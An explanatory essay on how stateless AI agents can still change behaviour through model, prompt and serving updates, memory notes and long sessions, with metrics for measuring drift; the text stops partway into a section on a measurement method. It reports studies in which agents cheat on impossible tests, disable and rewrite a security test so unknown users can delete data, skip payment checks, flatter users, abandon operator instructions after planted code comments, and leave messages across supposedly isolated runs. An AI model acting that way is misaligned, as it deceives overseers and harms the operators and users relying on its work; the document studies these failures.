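# Stateless AI agents and value drift through model updates

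## Stateless agents, versions and updates

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can plan a task, work through it in several steps and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or doing things on websites. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents similarly and adds that they work "with little to no human oversight". A session is one run of an agent, from its first input to its last action. Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, but a stateless agent starts every session from the same point and carries nothing over from earlier ones. It therefore cannot drift away from its original values through accumulated experience. But companies keep replacing the model, the instructions and the software that produce its behaviour, and each replacement may change that behaviour.

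*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide for companies that test AI products, describes a travel assistant whose owners have instructed it to recommend non-stop flights first. It does so for months, until the company that supplies the model quietly updates it and the assistant occasionally starts to ignore the instruction. No error appears, and although satisfaction scores fall, weeks pass before anyone notices the pattern. Suppose that on Monday a customer asks this assistant for a flight from Lisbon to Toronto on the 20th, and it lists a non-stop first. On Thursday another customer types the same request, and it lists a connection through Frankfurt first, though the same seats are still on sale. The assistant has no record of Monday, so nothing it went through in between can explain the difference.

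In the example, a new model caused the difference, but an outsider looking at Thursday's list could not know that. An employee of the travel site might have reworded the instructions. The flight-search tool might have started returning results in a different order, or an engineer at the model's supplier might have changed the software that runs the model without changing the model itself. Or perhaps nothing had changed and Thursday's customer was unlucky, since a language model's output involves chance.

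### What a session runs on

The core of an agent is a language model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to text. Serving software on the supplier's machines runs the model. It splits the incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number), uses the weights to compute how probable each possible next token is, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Settings such as the "temperature" control how often the software draws less probable tokens. Using the model does not change the weights.

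The context window is the largest number of tokens that one call to the model can use, including both input and output. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, put the usual size at 200,000 tokens and the largest at perhaps a million; an academic paper takes up about 10,000. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program at the user's end stores the conversation and resends all of it with every message. When the window fills up, a supervising program commonly replaces the early part of the conversation with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. Waites forced a compaction after a single message and then asked the agent whether one had happened. The agent confidently answered no and described the summary as a briefing supplied at the start. Adding one line of text with the number of compactions was enough to correct the answer. The travel assistant likewise couldn't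 reliably report what had happened to it since Monday unless somebody had written the answer into its context.

The rule about non-stop flights sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's input. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) calls it "the primary instrument of behavioral control". The software of OpenDev, the agent described in that paper, assembles the system prompt at the start from stored sections, each with a condition for including it. The sections and conditions stay fixed, but the resulting prompt can vary. The model also receives tool definitions, short descriptions of the functions it may call, such as a flight search or a command on a computer. The program that assembles all this, runs the tools and manages the sessions is the scaffold, or harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, counts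 the system prompt as part of the scaffold, but keeping the two separate makes it easier to say which one an update changed.

All this standing text can be much longer than the request. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reconstructs the input a model receives when an agent running on the OpenClaw framework comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. For one representative agent, the input contained about 25,300 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and configuration before any post was added. A typical 200-token post made up less than 0.8 per cent of the total.

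*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how these parts work together in a loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The loop would look much the same in a travel assistant. The scaffold builds a prompt from the instructions, the tool definitions, some facts about the environment and the customer's request, and sends it to the serving software. The software returns either a message for the customer or a tool call, such as a search for flights from Lisbon to Toronto on the 20th. For a tool call, the scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message and no further tool call. In Codex, OpenAI's server supplies the prompt's system message, the program on the user's machine supplies the tools and further instructions, and an outside tool server can change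 its list of tools during a conversation.

### Behaviour as a function of version and input

A version is everything that the operator of an agent fixes before a session begins, either directly or through its choice of supplier: the weights, the system prompt, the settings, the tool definitions and the software that serves the model and runs the loop. In everyday use, the word often means only the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats the weights as part of the model and a stored system prompt as part of the larger system around it, and excludes the user's input from the configuration. The distinction between model and system matters little to the travel site's customers, because a reworded system prompt and a new set of weights can both move Frankfurt to the top of the list.

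Write *v* for the version and *x* for the input, meaning the request together with the state of whatever the tools can reach: the seats on sale, the files in a folder, even the date if the scaffold puts it in the prompt. Write *y* for one complete course of a session, with every message and tool call in it. F_v(x) is then the probability distribution over all possible *y*. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, use a similar notation. They write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), weights and scaffold, and let the pair determine the probability of each action given the passing state of the session. Their Σ has a slot for memory, which many of the agents in their survey go on filling. In a stateless agent that slot is empty or frozen. If *h* is the record of all earlier sessions, statelessness means that

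Pr(y | v, x, h) = Pr(y | v, x),

and F_v(x) collects the right-hand side for every *y*.

If the distribution for the same *x* differs between Monday and Thursday, *v* must have changed, because nothing else could have. But a single pair of answers is very weak evidence about a distribution. If a version puts a non-stop first in 95 sessions out of 100, two independent sessions will differ on whether one comes first with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or roughly one time in ten, even without an update. Distinguishing chance from a new version therefore takes many runs of the same *x*. Also, not every new version changes behaviour. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in February 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 run about 40 per cent faster without changing the weights, which is a new version in this sense but may well have left F_v(x) the same.

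### Snapshots and movable names

Developers produce new weights through training, which has two broad stages. In pre-training, they run a model over an enormous body of text and other material while an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and the resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into a capable assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm strengthens the tendencies that led to high-scoring outputs. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Much of what a user would call a model's character, including its readiness to refuse a dangerous request, comes from post-training, which a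 developer can repeat without repeating the far more expensive pre-training.

A snapshot is a fixed set of model weights offered under its own name. Many snapshot names include a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The shorter name claude-sonnet-4-5 is movable and points to the newest dated snapshot of that model. At the time of Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave a week as the usual delay before such a name moved to a new snapshot. But a name without a date is no longer always movable. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company has used dateless names for fixed snapshots, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, since its 4.6 generation.

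The model behind OpenAI's chat-latest changes because the name follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed it at a newer snapshot on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and each time recommended other models for production use. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists no dated snapshot under the name, so an operator who builds on it cannot keep using the old snapshot after an update. However, when OpenAI pointed the names of several speech models at newer snapshots in January 2026, it kept the older ones available under their dates.

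Even when a customer pins a snapshot, other parts of the system can change. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling software can change while the model's name stays the same, and that this occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

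Those changes were public. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an attempt to detect unannounced changes from outside. The researchers queried 189 API endpoints run by ten suppliers every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities behind a single output token. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, coarser rounding of the weights, substitution of a model trained to imitate the original, and an edited system prompt as possible causes of such shifts. The 37 changes remain unconfirmed, and two suppliers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details. A shifted probability also does not show that any customer would have noticed.

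### Change control and the supply chain

Software firms use a routine called change control to change a running product without breaking it. Someone describes a proposed change, colleagues review it, and automatic tests run against it. A person with the authority to approve the change then does so. Engineers deploy it, often to a small share of users at first, monitor the results, and revert to the previous version if the results are bad.

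A line in the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went through most of this cycle in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers preparing for a wordier model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. They found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing and released the line on 16 April. By then, users were complaining that the agent had got worse. The engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. They reverted the line on 20 April. A programmer who had stayed with Opus 4.6 was therefore using a different version of the agent on 17 April than on 15 April, because the prompt had changed even though the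 weights had not.

Two other changes from the same spring lasted longer than four days. A lower default for how much the model reasons was in place from 4 March to 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept discarding earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle for an hour. Human and automatic code review and several kinds of test had all missed it. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like one broad, patchy decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that an outside audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, though InfoQ found the symptoms a close match. The move towards editing first is closer to a change of disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way, than slowness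 or repetition is.

Anthropic could run every step itself because it makes both the agent and the model. The travel site cannot, because it is at the end of a supply chain, the series of suppliers whose parts go into a product. Its scaffold uses other people's software libraries, and its model comes from a developer who depends on outside data, hired raters and many machines. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the buyer of a software library gets numbered versions and tests one before adopting it, whereas a hosted model can change at the same address without a new version number. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly observes that products that must pass validation can behave differently with no visible change to their own code. In these cases, another company has already proposed, reviewed and approved the change by its own standards,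 and the travel site's role begins at monitoring.

Value drift is, roughly, a lasting change in an agent's dispositions that those responsible for it neither intended nor approved. Statelessness closes off one route to value drift, to the extent that the agent really keeps nothing, in files or anywhere else. Does that remove the risk, or does the risk move into the update pipeline, meaning the people, data, code and machines that produce and deliver each new version? If it moves there, which harmful changes would review, signed records and a return to the earlier version catch?

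## What statelessness removes and what it leaves behind

An engineer can test whether an agent is stateless by holding the version and the input fixed, varying only what happened in earlier sessions, and checking whether the distribution of behaviour changes. With the travel assistant, she could make two copies, leave one unused and let the other serve a thousand customers who all complain about the price of non-stop flights. She then asks each copy several hundred times for a flight from Lisbon to Toronto on the 20th. If both list a non-stop first in about 95 sessions out of 100, the assistant passes. If the used copy does so in only 80, something from those thousand sessions has affected the later ones.

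Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran tests of this kind on simulated office assistants with eight kinds of memory. They replayed a stream of emails, memos and forms, pausing after every 200 items to give the same 40 requests to the assistant, which could not store anything new during the test, and to a copy without memory. They attributed an unsafe answer, such as one patient's details in a reply to another, to memory only if the copy without memory answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the share of such answers rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for memory systems that search widely through old material. It often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a system that favours recent items. These shares apply to the chosen requests and do not estimate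 how often the problem would occur in a real office.

Comparing an agent with a memoryless copy helps distinguish drift from the effects of changing inputs. The same researchers ran an email agent, with and without memory, on 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, dating from January 2000 to August 2001, when the company was approaching collapse. Unsafe answers accumulated in both versions because the emails became more frequent and more sensitive. Someone who saw only the stateless agent's record might have concluded that it was drifting.

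### Degrees of memory

A single call to a model depends only on the text in that call. In a long session, each step depends on the earlier ones, but the transcript is discarded when the session ends. Both are stateless as long as every session starts from the same point. An agent with files or a memory store is not stateless, because text from earlier sessions enters later ones. A model that learns while deployed is the furthest from stateless, because an algorithm keeps adjusting its weights in response to what users do. Researchers call this continual learning.

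A stored note is much easier to undo than a change to the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Notes are also far more common. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), persistent memory is now standard in production agents, from coding assistants to personal assistants.

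### How memory can change what an agent values

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that an agent's values can change in effect even if nobody retrains it, because values act through beliefs about the world. A child who learns where meat comes from may become a vegetarian, though she cared about animals all along. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people. If it stored that conclusion, then from the next session on, it would apply its values very differently. Most stored beliefs have no such effect (Herd's example is which folder a report belongs in), but both kinds enter memory the same way, and he sees no neat way to block one and keep the other.

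When Herd wrote this in April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in the way he had in mind. Later experiments have tested parts of the argument. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and write down the strategies it found. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4 per cent with its own notes in the context, although its weights had not changed.

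It is hard to tell from that experiment what in the notes caused the harm. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account. It compares sc(*H*), the set of situations in which a lesson from some history *H* is warranted, with sc(*m*), the set that the agent's note *m* covers. For example, a user asks an agent to delete an old to-do file and tells it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent writes that this user does not want it to ask before taking actions. The note covers more situations than the history warrants, so sc(*m*) is larger than sc(*H*). Suppose acting without asking is right only in the original context *c*₀ and harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows a note which includes the context does no harm. If the note omits the context, the rate of harmful actions rises to P(*x* ≠ *c*₀), the probability that the context *x* of the next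 task differs from the original.

The researchers generated such notes from 20 trivial coding chores, then gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks, including a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without memory, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in under 1 per cent of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66 to 81 per cent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the set of tasks. Raw transcripts of the chores had a smaller effect in most settings, which suggests that much of the problem arises when the agent writes the note. Note-writing can't explain all of it, because the transcripts left nothing out and still raised the rate of skipped checks.

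More capable models did not always do better. After ten sessions of legitimately repairing out-of-date tests, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74 per cent of programming problems that are impossible to pass honestly, up from 29 per cent without memory. The rate for Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, rose by only 4 percentage points. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model Liang and colleagues tested on these problems, rose from 18 to 19 per cent, so memory does not inevitably lead to much more cheating. The team designed the high-stakes scenarios to bring out the failure, and nearly all the models came from one company.

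Memories unrelated to work can still affect how an agent does a professional task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, such as skimming novels, and then a professional task, such as merging a large product catalogue. The models shifted 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings in their tool calls towards worse values, for instance choosing "quick" validation when the task needed a comprehensive check. With neutral memories, the figure was 5 to 12 per cent. The researchers had refined each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so these results are worst cases.

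These experiments support the weaker half of Herd's case. Agents refused less, checked less and cheated more because of text left by earlier sessions, and these changes in disposition last as long as the text does. None of the experiments shows an agent reasoning its way to a new moral conclusion and then continuing to act on it. Liang's agents misapplied a preference, which is a cruder failure and probably easier to fix.

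Finding the text to remove can still be difficult. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an agent built up memories while working under a self-description edited to favour quick, confident answers. The paper reports that restoring the original, cautious self-description did not restore the original behaviour, because the memories were still there.

### Learning while deployed

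If an agent's weights change during use, there may be no text to inspect. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways the agent's goals could then change.

When an agent keeps learning after deployment, its developer loses control over generalization, meaning what a model picks up from its training beyond the examples themselves. In ordinary post-training, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad habits, but a deployed agent learns from whatever job it has, and some jobs reward those habits. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and an agent that learns from sales or engagement figures might become less honest too.

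Another source of value drift is value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat several of its values as special cases of one simpler, broader value, as utilitarians have done with common-sense morality. An agent might notice that being helpful and being harmless conflict, and permanently rank one above the other. One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The essay responds that difficult work involves questioning subgoals, so agents will already have the habit of questioning, and that some developers deliberately encourage their models to reflect on their values. Whether such questioning would extend to an agent's highest goals is an open question, and the essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree. Continual learning clearly changes how long the results last, since a stateless agent's reflections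 disappear when the session ends.

The remaining route is spread between instances. If many copies of an agent share a memory bank or a stream of weight updates, a goal that one copy acquires can reach all of them. Goals that involve influencing future copies would be more likely to spread, since they give the agent a reason to pass them on.

All of this rests on analogy and a handful of early observations. The essay belongs to a series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, and Herd is one of the seven authors, so it does not count as independent support for his view. In the essay, the danger also depends on whether updates can carry the agent arbitrarily far from the model that the developer tested, and whether people can read them. Short notes in plain English are easy to read and unlikely to carry the agent that far.

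The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how learning in deployment would undermine safety testing. Today a developer trains a model, freezes it, has it evaluated and releases it. The evaluation describes the model people use because the weights don't change until the next update. Suppose instead that a coding assistant learns from every accepted or rejected suggestion. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security, so the assistant gradually learns to treat objections as a sign of legitimacy and refuses less. Six months later, the evaluators' report on its refusals is out of date. Testing it continuously would help only partly, because the assistant would learn from the tests too. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* raises the same problem for alignment methods, many of which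 assume a single static model.

The scenario is hypothetical, and according to the Oxford piece, leading models are still some way from learning like this at scale. But the logic seems sound, and it shows the main benefit of statelessness, which is that a test result stays true of the agent until the version changes.

### Drift inside one session

A stateless agent can still run for hours, and within a session it carries everything forward. Researchers use the term goal drift for an agent's gradual departure from the objective in its instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied it in a stock-trading simulation that other researchers had built in 2025. The system prompt tells the agent to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions instead. If *A* is the money in stocks that serve the stated goal, *M* the money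 in stocks that serve the other one and *B* the total, drift at a given step is

0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*)/*B*,

which is 0 when every dollar serves the goal and 1 when none does. Over 30 steps the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, and all the newer models stayed at about zero.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini partway through, with its transcript in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept consistently to the stated goal. So a firm that moves a running session to a better model does not necessarily get the better model's behaviour.

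*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, tested coding agents on more realistic work. Each agent did 12 programming tasks in a row, in random order, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one codebase, for example, the instruction told the agent to rely on a stored login check for speed and not to verify the user again before sensitive operations. In some runs the code also contained comments that argued against the instruction, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning from auditors. A simple pattern search checked whether each piece of new code followed the instruction. The study tested three pairs of values in both directions, with and without the comments, and ran each experiment ten times for each of three models.

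With the comments present, GPT-5 mini violated the speed instruction more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. Violation rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 hardly changed in that experiment. When the instruction was to send out raw user records and the comments contained demands for anonymity, both GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted heavily. When the instructions favoured security or privacy and the comments contained arguments for speed or convenience, those two models mostly followed their instructions, but Grok violated the privacy instruction.

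The operator did not approve the agent's drift towards insisting on login checks, though some readers will think the change is good. The agent moved away from the operator's instructions and towards what its training had probably taught it, which could be described as a return to the values in its weights. As Saebo and colleagues note, anyone who can add a comment to the code can trigger this drift, even by inventing a security concern. The three models tested are small and now fairly old, and the either-or instructions are somewhat contrived.

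In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 long coding sessions donated by developers. At various points they copied the session, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. They compared the answers with those the same model gave after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler. A model that would normally say it has no preferences might answer "Python" after a coding session. They scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the usual assistant's manner. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points. A later extension found a drop of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

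Across the collection, the shift was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of 0.03 points over 169 compactions. However, five AI judges gave conflicting results on whether the average shift was positive, and a readiness to name a favourite language is quite different from a change of values.

Ending a session discards the transcript, so one session's drift is not added to the next one's. The tendency to drift remains, and drift can start again within each long session. F_v(*x*) covers whole sessions, so a version that abandons an instruction by the ninth task today will tend to do the same tomorrow, given the same tasks and comments. The comments also stay in the code. Shorter sessions should help where drift builds up, as it did with GPT-5 mini, but much less where a shift appears near the start.

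### State outside the agent

The test for statelessness holds the input fixed, and the input includes whatever the agent's tools can reach. This makes the test too easy to pass. Split *x* into the request *q* and the surroundings *e*, such as the files in a folder. A session with course *y* may change the surroundings, so that the next one starts with

*e*′ = *g*(*e*, *y*),

where *g* stands for whatever the session's actions do to them. An engineer who puts *e* back before every run may find no influence from earlier sessions. If she leaves *e* alone, as happens in real use, the influence may be large. Someone who wants to know whether an agent will drift in practice should run the test both ways.

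Changes to a code repository persist even when the agent that edits it is stateless. In one case that Liang and colleagues constructed, a faulty permission check gave an unknown user an administrator's rights, and a correct test caught the fault. Agents with notes about repairing old tests disabled the test in 33 of 60 runs, and in 30 of those the rewritten test required that an unknown user be able to delete things. If an agent with no memory opens a repository with the rewritten test the next day and fixes the permission check, the test will fail, and the agent will have some reason to think that its fix was the mistake.

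Many coding agents read a project instruction file at the start of every session. If only people edit the file and changes go through review, it is part of the version, like the rest of the system prompt. If the agent may write to it, it is a memory. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent whose character is set out in a file called SOUL.md. According to the file, the agent wakes up fresh each session and its files are its memory, which it should read and update, but it must not modify SOUL.md. The agent's character therefore stays fixed as long as the agent obeys, but locking the file would be safer than relying on an instruction.

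A cache stores earlier results so that they don't have to be computed again. If the serving software caches only its intermediate calculations for text that many sessions share, the next token has the same probabilities as before and the agent passes. But suppose the travel site caches finished answers, storing the first reply to each question and showing it to everyone who asks the same thing. If the agent lists a non-stop flight first in 95 sessions out of 100, there is a 5 per cent chance that the first customer sees the connection through Frankfurt first instead. Every later customer who asks the same question then gets that chance result too, although nobody's values have changed.

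Some designers propose keeping memory on the user's own device and sending a stateless model only the parts it needs. This improves privacy, since the model's supplier cannot disclose memories it never received, and it lets the user read and delete the memory. But it has little effect on drift, which depends on whether the system as a whole carries information from one interaction to the next. The underlying model in the experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues was also stateless, and memory influenced it through text added to the input.

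An agent still counts as stateless while a version is in use, even if the company keeps its logs and later trains on them. The logs affect the agent only when the next version is released, so they act as a slow form of memory.

Isolation can also fail even when no one has designed a memory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in 2026, agents the company meant to keep isolated from one another left messages that later runs read. Calling an agent stateless is therefore a claim about every place the agent can write to, including places the operator has not thought of.

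### What forgetting costs

Herd explains why firms give agents memory despite these risks by comparing a stateless agent to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, a rare condition in which a person keeps old knowledge but can learn nothing new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but almost every job has exceptions, and somebody else would have to notice each one and add it to the instructions. Similarly, if a stateless agent takes an hour to work out why a program fails, it may take another hour in the next session, or not find the answer at all. The coding assistant in the Oxford piece makes the same mistake in the same codebase after a hundred corrections.

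Memory may also make agents safer. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, observes that agents tend to choose steps that make sense locally and lose sight of the overall objective, and that storing a statement of the goal counteracts this. So memory can reduce one kind of drift while causing another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that overseers can read memories written in plain language, and that an honest agent can better explain its past actions if it has a record of them.

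Firms may settle for memories that people can read and that limit how far the agent can drift from the model the firms tested. That essay expresses this hope, but it predicts that competition will push firms away from such limits if agents that learn through their weights turn out to be much more capable.

The operator of a stateless agent still needs a way to make corrections last. If the travel assistant books a non-refundable fare by mistake on Monday and a supervisor corrects the assistant, it will no longer have that correction on Thursday. To preserve it, someone has to rewrite the system prompt, change a tool or train new weights, and each of these changes produces a new version of the agent.

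## What counts as value drift between versions and how to measure it

Suppose the supervisor adds a line to the travel assistant's system prompt telling it to ask before it books a non-refundable fare. The new version does that, but it also starts questioning customers about ordinary searches and ends the session if they don't reply.

A change in dispositions counts as value drift only if it lasts and the people responsible for the agent neither intended nor approved it. The extra question about fares is not value drift, because the supervisor wanted it, but the other changes may be. It is easy to show that a change in a stateless agent is lasting, because a disposition that changes with an update stays changed until somebody replaces the version. It is harder to show that a disposition changed at all and that nobody meant it to.

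Researchers use similar terms in other ways. Bhatia (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traces how a model's values shift during post-training, when developers are deliberately changing them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses "disposition drift" for any change in a model's stable tendencies, intended or not. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes "version drift", in which the supplier changes how it delivers the same model, from "product drift", in which the model's name comes to refer to a different model or to none. Either can happen without any change in values.

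The definition of value drift does not depend on harm. Facchini had models from five suppliers act as venture investors and judge identical pitches, varying only the founder's gender, origin and university. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 combinations of model and test date. If a model had that preference from the start and keeps it, it has a questionable disposition but has not drifted. An unapproved change for the better is value drift, and the operator has reason to care about it because the next update may remove a good disposition that nobody chose, again without anyone noticing.

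### Ruling out other explanations

Suppose a coding assistant refused 4 per cent of requests last month and 9 per cent this month, with an update in between. The increase may come from a change in what users are asking. If more of them are asking how to break into computers, the old version would have refused more often too. An engineer can check by replaying the same stored requests to both versions. Replaying each request several times also shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

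If the difference survives, the new version may have lost some capability. It might, for example, decline long requests in Portuguese because it can no longer follow them. To find out, the engineer can pair each sensitive request with a harmless one of equal difficulty. A version that does worse on both has probably lost an ability, while one that does worse only on the sensitive requests has become less willing to help with them.

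The change may also be stylistic. If the new version opens with a warning and then gives the same help, a program that searches replies for apologetic phrases will count refusals that never happened. The form of the question can also mislead. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models about moral dilemmas and separately varied the wording, the order of the options and the answer labels. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. Huang traced this to a bias towards the word "no" and towards the option printed last, and found no clear preference for rejecting things. Sonnet 5 had no such bias towards "no". Yet when the models rated the actions on numerical scales, their average stances were about the same, at 0.06 for Sonnet 4.5 and −0.02 for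 Sonnet 5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A tester who asked only "do you approve?" would probably have reported a large shift in moral outlook between the two versions.

Finally, the supplier may have tightened its policy on hacking, in which case the additional refusals of hacking requests are an intended change. But if the same update also makes the model refuse to help students with ordinary chemistry homework, those refusals are an unintended side effect and count as value drift.

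Flattery is a harder example. A developer might train each new version partly on users' ratings. Users like praise and give it a thumbs-up, so the next version praises them more. The developer chose to train on ratings and the users chose how to rate, but nobody decided that the assistant should flatter people. This is value drift, even though the training worked as designed. It would not be value drift if testers noticed the flattery and a manager released the version anyway, because she would have approved the change, even if doing so was unwise.

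A warmer tone alone would be a change of style rather than values. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) makes a useful distinction by scoring overt praise separately from treating a delusional premise as true. A tester could show both versions a business plan with an obvious flaw. If the new version opens with a compliment but still points out the flaw, only its tone has changed.

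### Who decides that a change was unintended

An agent usually has several parties behind it, with different intentions. Facchini points out that a firm using a supplier's model answers for the system, while the supplier controls the model. Suppose the supplier deliberately makes its model more cautious about travel to conflict zones. This is the supplier's policy, but it may also be value drift in the agent of a travel site whose customers include aid workers. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who reports value drift should say whose intentions the agent has drifted from. Even if the site chose a movable model name and so agreed to receive updates, it didn't thereby approve what each update does.

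Developers can also easily decide after an update that they intended a change all along. The simplest protection is to write down, before release, which dispositions the update should change, in which direction, and by roughly how much. Any change beyond that counts as unintended until a named person approves it.

The person who judges whether an update went wrong should perhaps not always work for the operator. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that an operator should not set acceptable failure rates alone, because looser limits make more deployments look acceptable. They suggest a role for regulators, independent overseers or the communities that bear the risk, and they want operators at least to publish their limits with reasons. Their argument is about failure limits, but a company that judges its own updates has the same conflict of interest.

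### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas and colleagues also propose a simple statistic for comparing consecutive versions. Let *g*ₜ(*x*) be the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, abstaining, passing the case to a person or authorizing an action. Then

D = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

the share of requests whose outcome type differs between the two versions. In practice an engineer estimates it on a fixed set of test requests. If 40 out of 1,000 change type, D is 0.04.

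D can reveal changes that an overall rate conceals. If 20 of those requests went from answered to refused and the other 20 went the opposite way, the refusal rate would stay the same. But D doesn't show whether a change was for the better, and it counts a newly refused joke the same as a newly authorized payment. It also misses changes in content when the outcome type stays the same. When the travel assistant lists the connection through Frankfurt ahead of the non-stop flight, both versions have answered, so D is 0. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the changed requests and scoring the content of answers separately.

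Chance causes a further problem, because the formula treats each version as if it always chose the same outcome for the same request. Suppose the old version answers a request with probability *p* and the new one with probability *q*. Independent runs of the two will disagree with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

If both versions answer 95 per cent of the time, they disagree about one time in ten although nothing has changed, as the travel assistant's flight lists do. If the new version answers only 80 per cent of the time, they disagree 23 per cent of the time. If *p* is 0.5, D is 0.5 whatever *q* is, so D cannot detect a change on requests that the old version answered half the time, even if the new version always refuses them. An engineer has to run those requests many times and compare the two probabilities directly.

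For other requests, it helps to know how often a version gives different answers to the same prompt. Huang sent three models the same prompts twice, a few days or weeks apart. Answers differed in 1.2 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. A D of 0.05 on questions like these would therefore suggest a real change in Sonnet and nothing unusual in Luna. These figures also include the effect of anything the suppliers changed between the two rounds.

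### Kaplan's instrument

In October 2026 Kaplan published a more careful method, which treats a behavioural test like a laboratory scale. Before trusting a scale, a technician weighs the same object twice, weighs known standards, and states the smallest difference the scale can detect.

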